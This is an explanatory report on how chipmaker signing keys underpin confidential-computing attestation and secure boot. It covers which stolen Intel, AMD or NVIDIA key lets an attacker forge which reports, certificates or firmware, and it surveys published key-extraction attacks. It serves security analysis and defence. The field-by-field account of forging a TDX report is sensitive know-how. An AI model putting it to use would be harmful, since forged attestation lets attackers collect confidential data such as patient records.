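# What a stolen chipmaker root or firmware signing key would let an attacker forge

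## How chipmaker keys vouch for hardware and firmware

Chipmakers such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sign statements about their products with private cryptographic keys, which are long secret numbers. They use some keys to vouch that a particular chip is genuine and others to approve firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads before any operating system starts. People who use the chips remotely, especially cloud customers, rely on these signatures because they cannot inspect the machines themselves. A thief with a copy of such a key could sign false statements that would pass the usual checks.

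The harm from a stolen key depends on which key it is and who relies on it. In one ordinary use of these keys, a hospital wants to analyse patient records on a server it rents from a cloud company. The hospital is willing to trust the maker of the server's processor but would rather not have to trust the cloud company.

### Signatures, hashes and certificate chains

A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the United States government's specification, the security of the system depends on the secrecy of the private key. The check establishes only that the signer had the private key, so a signature made by a thief with a copy of the chipmaker's key passes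 just as the chipmaker's own signature does.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one byte gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same hash as the first. Signers therefore usually sign a file's hash instead of the file itself. Two parties can also compare hashes to check whether they have the same program.

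A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular owner. The hospital cannot keep a list of every chip's public key, but with certificates it needs only one key, the public half of the chipmaker's root key. In the simplest realistic chain, the root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, the intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip's device key, and the device key signs the chip's reports. The hospital checks these signatures in order, from the report up to the root.

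The root key is at the top of the chain, so it signs its own certificate. That signature proves nothing, so the hospital must already have a copy of the certificate that it trusts. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's technology for protected virtual machines, recommends building that copy into the checking software. If the software downloaded the certificate each time, an attacker on the network could substitute a fake.

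The intermediate key lets the chipmaker lock the root key away and use it rarely. Real chains can be longer. NVIDIA's chain for its network switches has two levels between the identity root and the device, and the lower one belongs to the individual factory that provisions the hardware.

### What an enclave protects, and from whom

The hospital can encrypt its records on disk and on the network, but a program has to hold them in memory in readable form to analyse them. On an ordinary rented server, the cloud company can read that memory because it controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers' virtual machines. Whoever controls the hypervisor can copy a customer's memory, extract encryption keys from it, or change the customer's program while it runs. Cloud companies try to prevent this with background checks and access audits, but Asad and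 colleagues point out that these are administrative controls and don't reduce what the hypervisor can do.

An enclave is an environment that the processor isolates from the machine's owner and operating system. It may hold one small program or a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, so the data is readable only inside the processor package. The processor also detects attempts to alter or swap the data. These protections shut out the cloud company's administrators, an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, and other customers on the same machine.

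The cloud company can still switch the machine off, and a bug in the hospital's own program remains a bug. Some information may also leak through side channels, such as the timing of operations. Physical attacks are harder to defend against, and the designs differ in which ones they cover. AMD's threat model, as Asad and colleagues describe it, excludes invasive attacks on a running machine. In *Intel TDX Demystified*, Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023) write that the threat model for Intel's equivalent includes probing of memory buses but excludes fault injection, such as disturbing a chip's power supply to make it err. The company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the building, so the hospital has to trust it not to carry out the excluded physical attacks, even though it distrusts the same company as the hypervisor's operator.

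Over a network, a server with an enclave can look identical to one without. The cloud company, or someone who had broken into it, could run the hospital's program unprotected and claim otherwise, alter the program before loading it, or run a different one that gives plausible answers. The hospital therefore needs proof that its unaltered program is running in a real enclave before it sends any records. Cheng and colleagues treat attacks on this proof as part of the threat because an attacker who can fake an enclave can collect confidential data that customers send willingly.

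### One attestation from start to finish

Remote attestation supplies the proof. It begins in the factory, where the chipmaker fuses a secret into each chip. The chip derives its device key from that secret, and the chipmaker issues a certificate for the key's public half. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that in AMD's design the device key also depends on the firmware version. A patched chip therefore signs with a new device key, which the old firmware is not supposed to be able to compute.

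When the cloud company starts the hospital's virtual machine, a small security processor inside the chip takes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code as it loads. On AMD's chips it works through the initial memory page by page:

$M_i = H(M_{i-1}, H(p_i), a_i, t_i, r_i)$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $p_i$ is the content of page $i$, $a_i$ its address, $t_i$ its type and $r_i$ its access permissions. Each value includes the one before it. Changing the order of the pages, their addresses or one byte of the measured code changes the final result. The measurement normally covers the virtual machine's own firmware, the operating system kernel and the settings it starts with. It does not cover what the machine later loads from disk or the network, unless the measured code checks it.

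The hospital now sends a challenge containing a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. Inside the enclave, the program generates a fresh key pair and keeps the private half there. It hashes the nonce together with the new public key and passes the result to the security processor, which copies it into a field reserved for the enclave's own data. The security processor adds the measurement, the firmware's version numbers, the machine's security settings and an identifier for the chip. It signs the whole with the device key. The product is the attestation report, on AMD's chips a file of about one kilobyte. (Some designs put one more key between the device key and the report, which lengthens the chain without changing the logic.)

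The hospital, or a service acting for it, is the verifier. It receives the report and the enclave's public key and checks the following.

1. **Certificate chain.** The root key that the verifier already holds must have signed the intermediate key's certificate, and the intermediate key must have signed the device key's certificate. Neither certificate may have expired.
2. **Revocation list.** The chipmaker publishes a signed list of certificates that verifiers must no longer accept. No certificate in the chain may appear on it.
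3. **Signature on the report.** Using the public key in the device's certificate, the verifier confirms that the device key signed this report and that nobody has changed it since.
4. **Version numbers.** The chipmaker raises a security version number when it patches a hole in the firmware. The verifier sets a minimum and rejects reports from anything older.
5. **Measurement and settings.** The measurement must match one of the verifier's reference values, the published or precomputed values that it treats as good. Debug mode, which can open the enclave's memory to the host, must be off.
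6. **Nonce and public key.** The verifier hashes its own nonce with the public key it received and compares the result with the field in the report.

The last check prevents replay and relay attacks. Without the nonce, an attacker's machine could replay a report that a genuine enclave produced last month. Without the public key, it could forward the hospital's challenge to a genuine enclave elsewhere, return that enclave's report, and then receive the records. The hospital encrypts its records to the key named in the report, and the private half of that key has never left the genuine enclave, so the attacker's machine cannot read them.

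If every check passes, the hospital opens an encrypted connection and sends the records. Larger operations often hand this step to a key broker, a service that gives out a decryption key only when a machine's report satisfies the broker's rules.

The checks all depend on the same signature. The version numbers, the measurement and the nonce are fields in a file, and the verifier trusts them because the file is signed. Someone who could sign with a certified device key could set those fields to any values.

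Even a genuine report doesn't prove that the enclave is safe. The measurement identifies the code but doesn't show whether the code is any good, so a program with a back door still produces a valid report. The nonce proves that the chip signed after the hospital asked, but the measurement dates from launch, and an attacker may have exploited a bug since then. To produce reference values, Asad and colleagues note, the customer has to be able to rebuild its software byte for byte, because a single timestamp inside a program file is enough to change the measurement.

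*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's vendor-neutral description, separates the verifier from the party that acts on its result. A hospital could leave the six checks to a specialist service and accept the service's signed answer. This is convenient, but the hospital then depends on one more signature.

A server that runs AI models usually also has a graphics processor (GPU), which needs its own report. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same sequence for NVIDIA's GPUs: a nonce, a signed report, a certificate chain, a revocation check and a comparison with reference values. According to the paper, the reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware also come from a service that NVIDIA runs, so the chipmaker supplies the chip, the key that vouches for it and the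 values that count as correct.

### Secure boot

Attestation shows an outsider what a machine has started, but it does not prevent the machine from starting something else. For firmware, secure boot provides that protection. It runs inside the chip each time the power comes on and involves no remote party.

The chip starts by running a small amount of code in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can alter after manufacture. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, part of the documentation for an open-source security chip, describes ROM code that does a little setup, verifies the signature on the next piece of software, and only then runs it. That software can check the next piece in the same way, and so on until all the firmware has been verified.

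For the first check, the chip needs a public key it can trust. The firmware file may carry the key along with the signature, but an attacker could supply a file with his own key, so manufacturers burn a hash of the right key into the chip's fuses. AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA contribute to Caliptra, an open design published by the industry group CHIPS Alliance. According to the code's documentation (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), the ROM code hashes the public keys in the firmware file and compares the result with the fuses, and if the two differ, the boot fails. NVIDIA's GPUs follow the same principle. They run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

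The hospital depends on the firmware signature check as much as on attestation. Firmware typically sits in a flash memory chip on the motherboard, which the server's administrator can rewrite. The security processor's firmware handles the keys that encrypt the enclave's memory. If the cloud company could run its own version of that firmware, it could take the keys and read the records. It can't, because it can't produce the chipmaker's signature.

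A chip needs only the public half of the firmware signing key to do all this. The private half is never stored on the server, so nobody can extract it from there. A thief has to get it from the chipmaker or from whoever signs on the chipmaker's behalf. Device keys are more exposed to extraction because the secret behind each one sits inside a chip that somebody other than the chipmaker owns.

A compromised verification key is hard to replace when the code that uses it can never change, so designers have to plan for replacement in advance. The Open Compute Project, which sets common requirements for data-centre hardware, asks that secure boot support revoking or rotating the key that verifies signatures.

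### Different jobs, usually different keys

Attestation and secure boot both rely on a chipmaker's signature, but they usually depend on different keys. The root key and the keys below it let outsiders identify chips. The chipmaker uses the firmware signing key to sign code, and the chip checks that signature before running the code. A thief with only the root key could not get a chip to load altered firmware, and a thief with only the firmware signing key could not issue a certificate for an invented chip.

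General practice favours separate keys for authenticating firmware and signing measurements. NIST advises government agencies not to use signature key pairs for any other purpose. Caliptra authenticates firmware updates separately from signing measurements, which each device does with its own unique attestation key.

But chipmakers choose whether to keep these keys separate, and at least one has not always done so. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) examined three generations of AMD server processors and found that the chips checked the security processor's firmware with a public key identical to AMD's root key for attestation. Zen 3, the newest generation studied, used a different key to check the part of the firmware that manages enclaves, but still used the root key to check the system software beneath it. This seems to conflict with Asad and colleagues, who write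 that AMD uses its root key only to sign the intermediate key. For the chips that Buhren and Krachenfels studied, their finding is the better evidence because it comes from the boot process itself. Anyone assessing a theft therefore needs to check how the exact chip generation uses its keys.

Attestation depends on secure boot even when the two use separate keys, because firmware takes the measurement and assembles the report. A verifier who trusts a report must also trust that secure boot kept out malicious firmware.

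### Trust in one company

The hospital now trusts the chipmaker instead of the cloud company and everyone who works there. Asad and colleagues write that this kind of deployment "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". They explain that AMD's threat model assumes that nobody built a back door into the silicon, that AMD keeps its root keys secure, that the security processor's firmware has no exploitable flaw, and that AMD's certificate service issues authentic certificates.

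Publishing source code only slightly reduces customers' dependence on the chipmaker. Customers can audit the code Intel publishes for important parts of its system, but Cheng and colleagues observe that they must still trust that the version Intel signed is the one they read. Birkholz and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromises the factory process that puts keys into chips can forge evidence later, and that the keys protecting this process also need protection.

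The verifier's six checks all assume that the chipmaker has kept its keys safe. The revocation list comes closest to testing this, but it helps only after the chipmaker has discovered a theft and published the entry.

Asad and colleagues count the concentration of trust in AMD as an advantage, since a failure there would be a single well-defined event, whereas any of a large number of people could cause a failure in an ordinary cloud deployment. That seems right about the cause of a failure, but it is less informative about how far the damage would spread. A hospital that loses faith in one cloud company can move its records to another, but if the new servers contain chips certified under the same root key, the move gives no protection against a thief who holds that key.

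## Working out which key was lost and what it can sign

Anyone with a copy of the stolen private key can compute the matching public key and look for it among the chipmaker's published certificates. If investigators have only a forgery, they can try the published public keys on it until one verifies the signature. A firmware signing key may have no certificate, in which case investigators have to compare its public key with the key or hash stored in the chip.

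A certificate also limits what its key may sign. One field sets whether the key may issue certificates, and another sets how many levels of issuing keys may sit below it. A verifier that enforces these limits rejects anything signed outside them, so one stolen key can be much more useful to a thief than another from the same company.

### Intel's keys

Intel's two enclave technologies, Software Guard Extensions (SGX) for small programs and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) for whole virtual machines, share a certificate chain. According to Schambach and colleagues, the machine's SGX device key, which Intel calls the PCK, signs the key that signs a TDX report.

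Intel's (2020) specification for SGX certificates describes the chain of signing keys. The root key is above two intermediate keys, one for single-processor servers and one for multi-processor servers. A thief with either intermediate key could certify device keys for machines that do not exist, but could not create another issuing key, because the certificates for both intermediate keys forbid it. A thief with the root key could make a new intermediate key and everything under it.

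The root key also certifies a second key, which cannot issue certificates. Intel uses this second key to sign the data on security version numbers that verifiers use to judge whether a machine is patched. A thief with only this key could pass off outdated firmware as current, but would still need a device key to sign the report.

Intel uses the same keys to sign certificates and revocation lists. The root key signs one revocation list, and each intermediate key signs the list for the device certificates it issued. A thief with an intermediate key could therefore certify an invented machine and, once Intel had noticed, sign a false list that left it out. The thief would also have to get that list to the verifier, which may not be hard. Intel supplies a caching server that lets a cloud company keep certificates and related data on its own network, so the company whose machine is being checked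 may also be the one delivering the revocation list.

A device key belongs to one machine, but an attacker could also steal it from elsewhere. Sharemind's *Intel SGX Remote Attestation*, the documentation for a confidential data analysis product, explains that each processor derives its device key from a unique root provisioning key, of which Intel keeps a copy. Morphisms' *Key Derivation*, a second-hand account, adds that Intel generates these root keys in a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for holding keys) at an offline facility and stores them in secure databases. Intel's *Platform Security Services Overview* (2023) places the Intel Key Generation Facility within a company called DCP LLC, so an investigation might have to look beyond Intel's own staff.

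A thief with a copy of such a database could impersonate a huge number of machines without the root key. The theft would also be harder to recover from than the forging of a batch of invented machines, because every key in the database would match a real processor, and most of those processors would belong to honest customers.

Servers with several processors, by contrast, generate shared root keys only after assembly and then register with an online service. Intel stores the root keys of servers that register directly with that service and discards those of servers that register indirectly, while requesting a certificate. A flag in the device certificate records whether Intel stores that server's keys, so an owner could check it after a break-in at the service.

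According to Sharemind, only a small enclave written by Intel can derive a machine's device key, and the processor uses the identity of the enclave's signer in the derivation. A thief with Intel's signing key for that enclave could presumably sign his own enclave and derive the device key of any SGX machine he could run it on.

### AMD's and NVIDIA's keys

AMD calls its root, intermediate and device keys the ARK, ASK and VCEK. It keeps the root key in hardware security modules, according to Asad and colleagues. AMD's certificate specification puts the product name in all three certificates, which suggests that each product line has a separate chain. If so, a thief who stole the root key for one generation of server processors could not use it to certify chips of the next. On the older chips that Buhren and Krachenfels examined, the root key also approves firmware, so a thief who stole it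 could both certify chips and sign malicious firmware.

AMD's device keys change with the firmware version, so an attacker who steals one can sign only as one chip at one version. An attacker who steals the seed used to derive those keys can sign as that chip at every version. Researchers have extracted such seeds from AMD's Milan processors.

Some cloud companies do not want customers to be able to identify individual chips. AMD offers them an alternative signing key, the VLEK, whose certificate omits the chip's identifier. AMD keeps the seeds for these keys itself. If someone stole a cloud company's seeds, it would probably compromise every machine that company had enrolled, and without identifiers a verifier could not easily tell the machines apart.

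AMD's key server publishes a revocation list for each product line. Asad and colleagues leave the choice of minimum firmware version to the verifier, so their procedure has no equivalent of Intel's signed version data.

NVIDIA's GPUs have an identity key built into the hardware. At boot, the GPU derives a second key, certifies it with the identity key, and uses it to sign attestation reports. Verifiers check whether a certificate is still valid through an online service instead of a revocation list. A thief who could sign NVIDIA's reference values could make altered firmware look correct to a verifier, but the GPU would still not load that firmware without a signature from the firmware signing key.

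Some customers use an outside service to check attestation reports. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, describes Intel's Trust Authority as a hosted attestation service independent of the cloud provider, and NVIDIA runs a similar service for GPUs. A thief with the key that signs such a service's results could forge them without a chip, certificate or attestation report, but could deceive only the customers who rely on that service.

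### How far each loss reaches

The last column of the table lists the genuine machines or customers that would lose reliable proof once verifiers stopped trusting the key. It does not show how many people a thief could deceive before then. For example, a hospital that accepts any up-to-date Intel server will accept a report forged with one stolen device key, even if the key came from a machine the hospital has never used.

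| Maker | Key | What it signs | Who holds it | Who loses reliable proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Root key | Intermediate certificates, the certificate of the version-data key, a revocation list | Intel | Every SGX and TDX machine |
| Intel | Intermediate keys (two) | Device certificates and their revocation lists | Intel | All single-processor servers, or all multi-processor ones |
| Intel | Version-data key | Data on current and outdated security version numbers | Intel | Every SGX and TDX machine, as regards its patches |
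| Intel | Device key (PCK) | The key that signs a machine's reports | The machine; Intel has the secret behind it or, for some multi-processor servers, discards it | One machine |
| Intel | Registration service's signing key | Permission for a new processor to join a server | Intel's online service | Multi-processor servers registered there |
| Intel | Enclave signing key | The enclave that derives device keys | Intel | Potentially every SGX and TDX machine |
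| AMD | Root key (ARK) | The intermediate certificate; on some older chips, firmware too | AMD, in hardware security modules | Apparently one product line |
| AMD | Intermediate key (ASK) | Device certificates | AMD | Apparently one product line |
| AMD | Device key (VCEK) | Attestation reports | The chip | One chip at one firmware version |
| AMD | Cloud signing key (VLEK) | Attestation reports without a chip identifier | The cloud company's machines; AMD has the seeds | Probably one cloud company's enrolled machines |
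| NVIDIA | Identity root and intermediate keys | Certificates for device identity keys | NVIDIA; for its switches, one level belongs to each factory | Every product below the stolen key |
| NVIDIA | Device identity key | The key that signs a GPU's reports | The GPU | One GPU |
| NVIDIA | Reference-value key | Expected measurements of firmware and drivers | NVIDIA | Every GPU model whose values it signs |
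| NVIDIA | Certificate-status key | Answers on whether a certificate is still valid | NVIDIA's online service | Every device whose status it reports |
| All three | Firmware signing keys | Firmware, including processor microcode | The chipmaker, or whoever signs for it | Every chip that checks firmware with the matching public key |
| Intel, NVIDIA | Hosted attestation keys | Verdicts on attestation reports | The online service | Customers who rely on that service |

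### A secret shared by a whole generation

Some secret keys can't be used to sign anything, but a leak still weakens a whole generation of chips. *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* describes how the security company Positive Technologies recovered such a key from Intel hardware.

The key protects the Converged Security and Management Engine, a small computer inside Intel's chips with its own firmware and keys. At the factory, Intel generates a unique set of secret values for each chip, encrypts them with the Fuse Encryption Key, and burns the result into the chip's fuses. Every chip of a generation shares this 128-bit key. A laboratory with an electron microscope can see which fuses have burnt out, but it can't decrypt the values without the key.

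The researchers recovered the Fuse Encryption Keys of two generations of low-power processors, Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake, and published them. A hardware flaw let them read the key out of a chip, and they had to do this only once per generation because all chips in a generation share the same key. Intel cannot correct the flaw in chips it has already sold.

To impersonate a particular chip, an attacker still needs that chip's own fuse values. He has to get them from the chip itself, either through another flaw or by taking it apart under a microscope, which destroys it. The fuse values and the Fuse Encryption Key together give him the chip's root secrets, including its private key for EPID, an Intel attestation scheme, so he can pose as that chip to a remote service. A firmware update normally gives the engine new keys by raising the security version number, but this no longer helps because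 someone with the root secrets can recompute the keys for any version.

Positive Technologies warns that newer Intel chips have the same design flaw. To exploit it there, an attacker would need a new way to run code inside the engine.

SGX has a similar arrangement with a different key. In August 2024 Mark Ermolov, a researcher affiliated with Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted an SGX root key from a chip's fuses. Intel (2024) replied that the key was still encrypted, and that even a decrypted copy would apply only to that system. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* also describes the extracted key as useless without the Global Wrapping Key, which decrypts it.

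On 31 March 2026 Ermolov announced that he had the Global Wrapping Key from a Gemini Lake machine. That answers the first half of Intel's 2024 reply but not the second. Intel (2026) says that the wrapping key decrypts a "device-specific" SGX key, and that the problem is limited to Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, and does not affect TDX.

Every Gemini Lake machine has lost a layer of protection, but an attacker must still extract the fuse key from each machine he wants to impersonate. He also cannot pass off an invented machine as real, because the wrapping key cannot sign a certificate. Unmitigated Risk concludes that the entire hierarchy of fuse-based keys is compromised for that generation, which goes too far if it means that every machine has already lost its keys.

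A key extracted from a single Gemini Lake machine is enough to cause trouble for a verifier that accepts that generation. Intel described its first changes to the attestation service as informational. The service now refers to a security advisory for one affected processor model. A cautious verifier could go further and refuse the whole generation.

### Copied keys and borrowed signatures

What an attacker can sign depends on the key, but the remedy depends on how the attacker got the signature. The attacker may have copied the key, or used the chipmaker's signing service for a while without copying it. An insider at the chipmaker may have made the signature, or a government may have ordered the chipmaker to make it. Or a flaw in the signature algorithm or the signature check may have let the attacker do without the key.

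A thief with a copy of the key can sign on his own computer for as long as verifiers accept the key. The chipmaker's logs don't record these signatures, and he can put any dates on the certificates. The chipmaker then has to doubt everything the key appears to have signed, unless it has a complete record of its own signatures. Intel's registration service keeps a partial record, a database of the certificates Intel issued for processors in multi-processor servers, and rejects any processor that isn't in it. But a verifier that checks only an attestation report's certificate chain doesn't consult that database.

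The researchers who extracted secrets from Intel and AMD chips in the work described above did not obtain a chipmaker's private root key. A lack of public reports of such a theft would be weak evidence that none had happened, because copying a key leaves the original in place and forgeries made with the copy verify normally.

One well-known theft from a chipmaker involved a different kind of key. In February 2022 a group calling itself Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and leaked files that included two code-signing certificates with their private keys. Windows uses such certificates to identify the publisher of a program or driver. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with them under a compatibility rule for old certificates, and malware signed as NVIDIA software soon appeared.

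The two certificates did not give anyone control over a GPU, because NVIDIA's hardware does not accept firmware signed with a Windows publisher's certificate, and neither certificate could certify a device key. They put Windows users at risk, including those who owned no NVIDIA hardware, and the remedy was to make Windows refuse the drivers.

Hardware security modules, such as those that hold AMD's root key, are designed to prevent keys from being copied, but they still sign whatever an authorised user submits. An intruder who takes over an authorised account can collect signatures until someone locks him out, and afterwards he has only those signatures. If the logs are reliable, the chipmaker can list the signatures and deal with each one, and it may be able to keep using the key.

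A single signature can still do serious damage. If the intruder gets Intel's root key to sign an intermediate certificate for his own key pair, he can keep certifying machines without further access to Intel until verifiers receive a revocation list that includes that certificate. A signature on a device certificate would let him fake one machine. Anyone can copy a signed firmware file, and it will load on every compatible chip until those chips reject its version.

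### Signatures from the chipmaker itself

According to Sharemind's documentation, customers must trust Intel to store its intermediate key securely and to use it only in the documented ways. A chipmaker could store its key securely and still use it in undocumented ways.

An insider's request may look like ordinary work in the logs. Under a government order, the company may know what it has signed but be forbidden to say so. The revocation list is little help in that case, because the company that publishes it is under the order. Governments have tried to force companies to sign software for other products. In 2016 a United States court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the passcode protection on one iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after getting into the phone another way.

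Positive Technologies describes a debugging module for Intel's chips that could serve the same purpose. The module is absent from the firmware that Intel distributes to computer makers, and it can run with access to a chip's root secrets. Positive Technologies believes that Intel's engineers use it to diagnose hardware failures, and calls it a backdoor. Its researchers never obtained a copy, so they base the charge on what the design permits, and no misuse is known. If they are right about the design, an insider or a government would only have to ask Intel to use a tool it already has.

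Requiring several employees to approve each signature makes it harder for one dishonest insider to misuse the key, but it does not protect against an order addressed to the whole company.

### When nobody needs the key

In February 2025, according to Unmitigated Risk, Google found that AMD's processors used an insecure hash when checking microcode signatures, which allowed malicious microcode to load. An attacker did not need to steal AMD's private key, and replacing the key alone would not have fixed the problem, because the flaw was in the signature check.

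A break in the signature algorithm itself would expose many more keys than a theft would. Intel's certificates use the ECDSA algorithm on a 256-bit curve, and AMD's attestation reports use it on a 384-bit curve. ECDSA is secure only as long as nobody can work out a private key from its public key, which certificates publish. A sufficiently large quantum computer could do that calculation. Anyone able to do it could get Intel's root key, and the device key of any AMD chip whose certificate they could download, without breaking into anything. New ECDSA keys would be just as exposed, so the chipmaker would have to change the algorithm, which could mean new chips wherever unalterable ROM code checks the signatures.

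The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that American officials had urged a faster move to new cryptography because of discoveries about methods now in use, although they saw no immediate and widespread threat. As of early December 2026, the discoveries were unpublished, so outsiders could not tell whether they affected ECDSA.

On 30 November, Anthropic published separate results on lattice cryptography, the basis of some of the intended replacements. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the new attack does not break ML-DSA, an American standard for signatures that should withstand quantum computers.

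Intel plans to add quantum-resistant cryptography as it phases out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Under Intel's 2020 specification, the ECDSA root certificate is valid until the end of 2049.

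## Forged attestation reports from machines with no enclave

A verifier checks only a file and its attached certificates, which it receives over the network, and never examines the processor itself. An ordinary computer can send the same kind of file, and the file will pass verification if the computer's owner has a private key that the chipmaker has certified.

An outsider cannot check every step a genuine Intel server takes to produce a TDX report. *SoK* (2025), an overview of protected virtual machines in public clouds, describes the steps. The TDX module, Intel's firmware for managing the enclaves, supplies a report with a check value that only the same processor can verify. An Intel program called the quoting enclave verifies that value and signs the report with an attestation key. The attestation key has already been signed with the device key, and Intel has signed the device key's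 certificate.

The hospital can check the signatures but not the check value. It assumes that the quoting enclave has checked that value, because a genuine server certifies only that enclave's attestation keys. A thief who has the device key can certify other keys too. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues made their own attestation keys and signed them with a device key from a real server. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report without an enclave. One device key was enough for both technologies because both rely on the same Intel program to certify attestation keys.

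### The fields of an Intel report

A TDX report describes the enclave and the firmware beneath it, and includes the signatures and certificates that support the description. The last column of the table shows what a thief with a device key would write to satisfy a careful verifier.

| Field | What it records on a genuine machine | What the verifier compares it with | What the thief writes |
|---|---|---|---|
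| Launch measurement (MRTD) | Hash of the virtual machine's initial contents | The customer's reference value | A copy of the reference value |
| Runtime measurements (RTMRs) | Hashes of firmware data and of software that loads later | The customer's reference values | Copies of the reference values |
| TDX module measurement (MRSEAM) | Hash of the firmware that manages enclaves | The value for a module that Intel released | A copy of that value |
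| TDX version number (TEE TCB SVN) | How recent that firmware is | Intel's signed version data | The current version |
| Attributes | Settings such as debug mode | The customer's rules | Debug off |
| Report data | 64 bytes that the enclave supplies | A hash of the nonce and the public key received | A hash of the nonce and his own public key |
| Quoting enclave's identity | Which program holds the attestation key | The identity that Intel publishes | A copy of that identity |
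| Attestation public key | The key that verifies the report's signature | The device key's signature | His own key, which he has signed |
| Device certificate | The chip's identity, version numbers and public device key | The intermediate key's signature, the revocation list and Intel's version data | Nothing: he attaches the real certificate unchanged |

The thief can write anything in the first eight rows, but a verifier that compares a value with the expected one will reject it if it is wrong. The right values are rarely secret. Intel publishes its own, and anyone can compute the customer's reference values if the customer's software is public. If the software is private, the cloud company can still compute them, because it receives the software in order to start it. The hospital sends the nonce in its challenge.

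The thief uses the report data to get the records. He generates a key pair on his own computer and includes the public key in the report data's hash. The hospital finds the hash it expected and encrypts its records with that public key, so he can decrypt them with his private key.

SGX reports identify a program by MRENCLAVE, a hash of the program as loaded, and MRSIGNER, which identifies its developer (*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, 2026). Some customers check only MRSIGNER so that they can update a program without changing their rules. A genuine processor fills in MRSIGNER only after checking the developer's signature on the program, but the forger can copy the developer's identity into the field without that signature.

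A thief who has taken a server's key is limited only by the certificate, which he cannot alter without Intel's intermediate key. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper on proving where enclaves run, an Intel server derives its device key from values that reflect the chip's identity and patch level. The thief's forgeries are therefore tied to the chip and patch level from which he took the key. When Intel raises the minimum version, they begin to look like reports from an unpatched server, unless he can take the key again after the update.

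AMD's signed reports include the chip's identifier and firmware versions, which a careful verifier compares with those in the device certificate. An attacker who steals an AMD device key has to copy these values from the certificate, but can choose the measurement and report data as freely as on Intel's system.

Intel's verification software gives each report a status based on the signatures, the revocation list and the version numbers. The best status is UpToDate. The software cannot check whether the launch measurement is the right one, because only the customer knows which program it meant to run. The customer has to compare the measurement with the expected value itself, and some verifiers leave this optional. OpenZeppelin (2025), a security company, describes a verifier for blockchains that compares measurements with an approved list only if that check is switched on. A customer that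 relied on UpToDate alone would accept any program, even when the report was genuine.

### One real chip or any number of invented ones

A thief with a device key can sign any number of reports on any number of computers, but every report carries the same chip's certificate. A service that expects each server to register once could notice one processor registering a thousand times. If the thief registers once with each of several services that don't compare records, each would see one apparently normal server. If he uses the key against only one hospital, there may be no duplicate to find.

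Intel can stop all of these forgeries by revoking one device certificate, but the real server will then fail attestation too. This matters little if the thief owned the server, though it would be a problem for an honest owner whose machine still works.

A thief with an intermediate key can forge the certificate as well as the report. He chooses the chip's identifier, so each forgery can seem to come from a different new server. Because no real server has that identifier, there is no owner to notice its misuse. He also chooses the processor's version numbers, so the invented servers never have to look out of date.

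To stop the forgeries, Intel would have to revoke the intermediate certificate, which would also make every genuine server certified under that key fail attestation. Revoking the invented chips one at a time would do little, because Intel issued none of their certificates and so has no list of them, and the thief can replace each one as soon as a verifier refuses it. If the thief had the root key, revoking the intermediate certificate would not be enough, and verifiers would have to stop trusting the root certificate they hold.

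A forged report looks much the same to the hospital whether the attacker stole one chip's key or used an intermediate or root key. If Intel's records are complete, it can tell which happened by checking whether it issued the device certificate. If it did, the attacker probably stole that chip's key, and the damage may be confined to one identity. If it did not, the attacker used an intermediate or root key, and every certificate below that key is in doubt. This check ought to come early in any investigation.

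### Keys from real machines

In the best-known public experiments, researchers took a key from one real machine and used it to impersonate that machine. Nobody is known to have demonstrated forging reports from invented chips with a real chipmaker's root or intermediate key, so the account of that forgery is based on how verifiers check certificates, which is well documented.

SGAxe is an early example. In *CacheOut*, van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues (2020) used software alone to extract an attestation key from a fully updated SGX machine that Intel considered trusted. They then signed reports with contents of their own choosing, and Intel's attestation service accepted the reports. To demonstrate this publicly, they set up a Twitter bot that signed whatever people sent it, so anyone could pass attestation without owning an SGX machine. The bot signed more than 100 reports within two hours,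 and Intel's service kept trusting the key for a month after the researchers published their paper.

The key stolen in the SGAxe attack belonged to EPID, Intel's older attestation scheme, which in some modes hides which chip signed a report. A developer who received a forgery might therefore not have been able to tell which key to block. Intel's current scheme attaches an identifiable device certificate to each report, which gives the machine's owner less privacy but makes a single stolen key easier to revoke. Van Schaik and colleagues knew of no criminal use of SGAxe, but thought it very unlikely to leave traces in ordinary logs.

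WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, followed in September 2025. It targeted SGX on third-generation Xeon servers, which use DDR4 memory. Briefly's *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX ECDSA Key via DDR4 Memory-Bus Interposer* quotes the researchers as saying they extracted an SGX attestation key from a machine "in fully trusted status". *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the equipment cost under $1,000 and the work took under 45 minutes. The forged SGX reports passed Intel's verification library.

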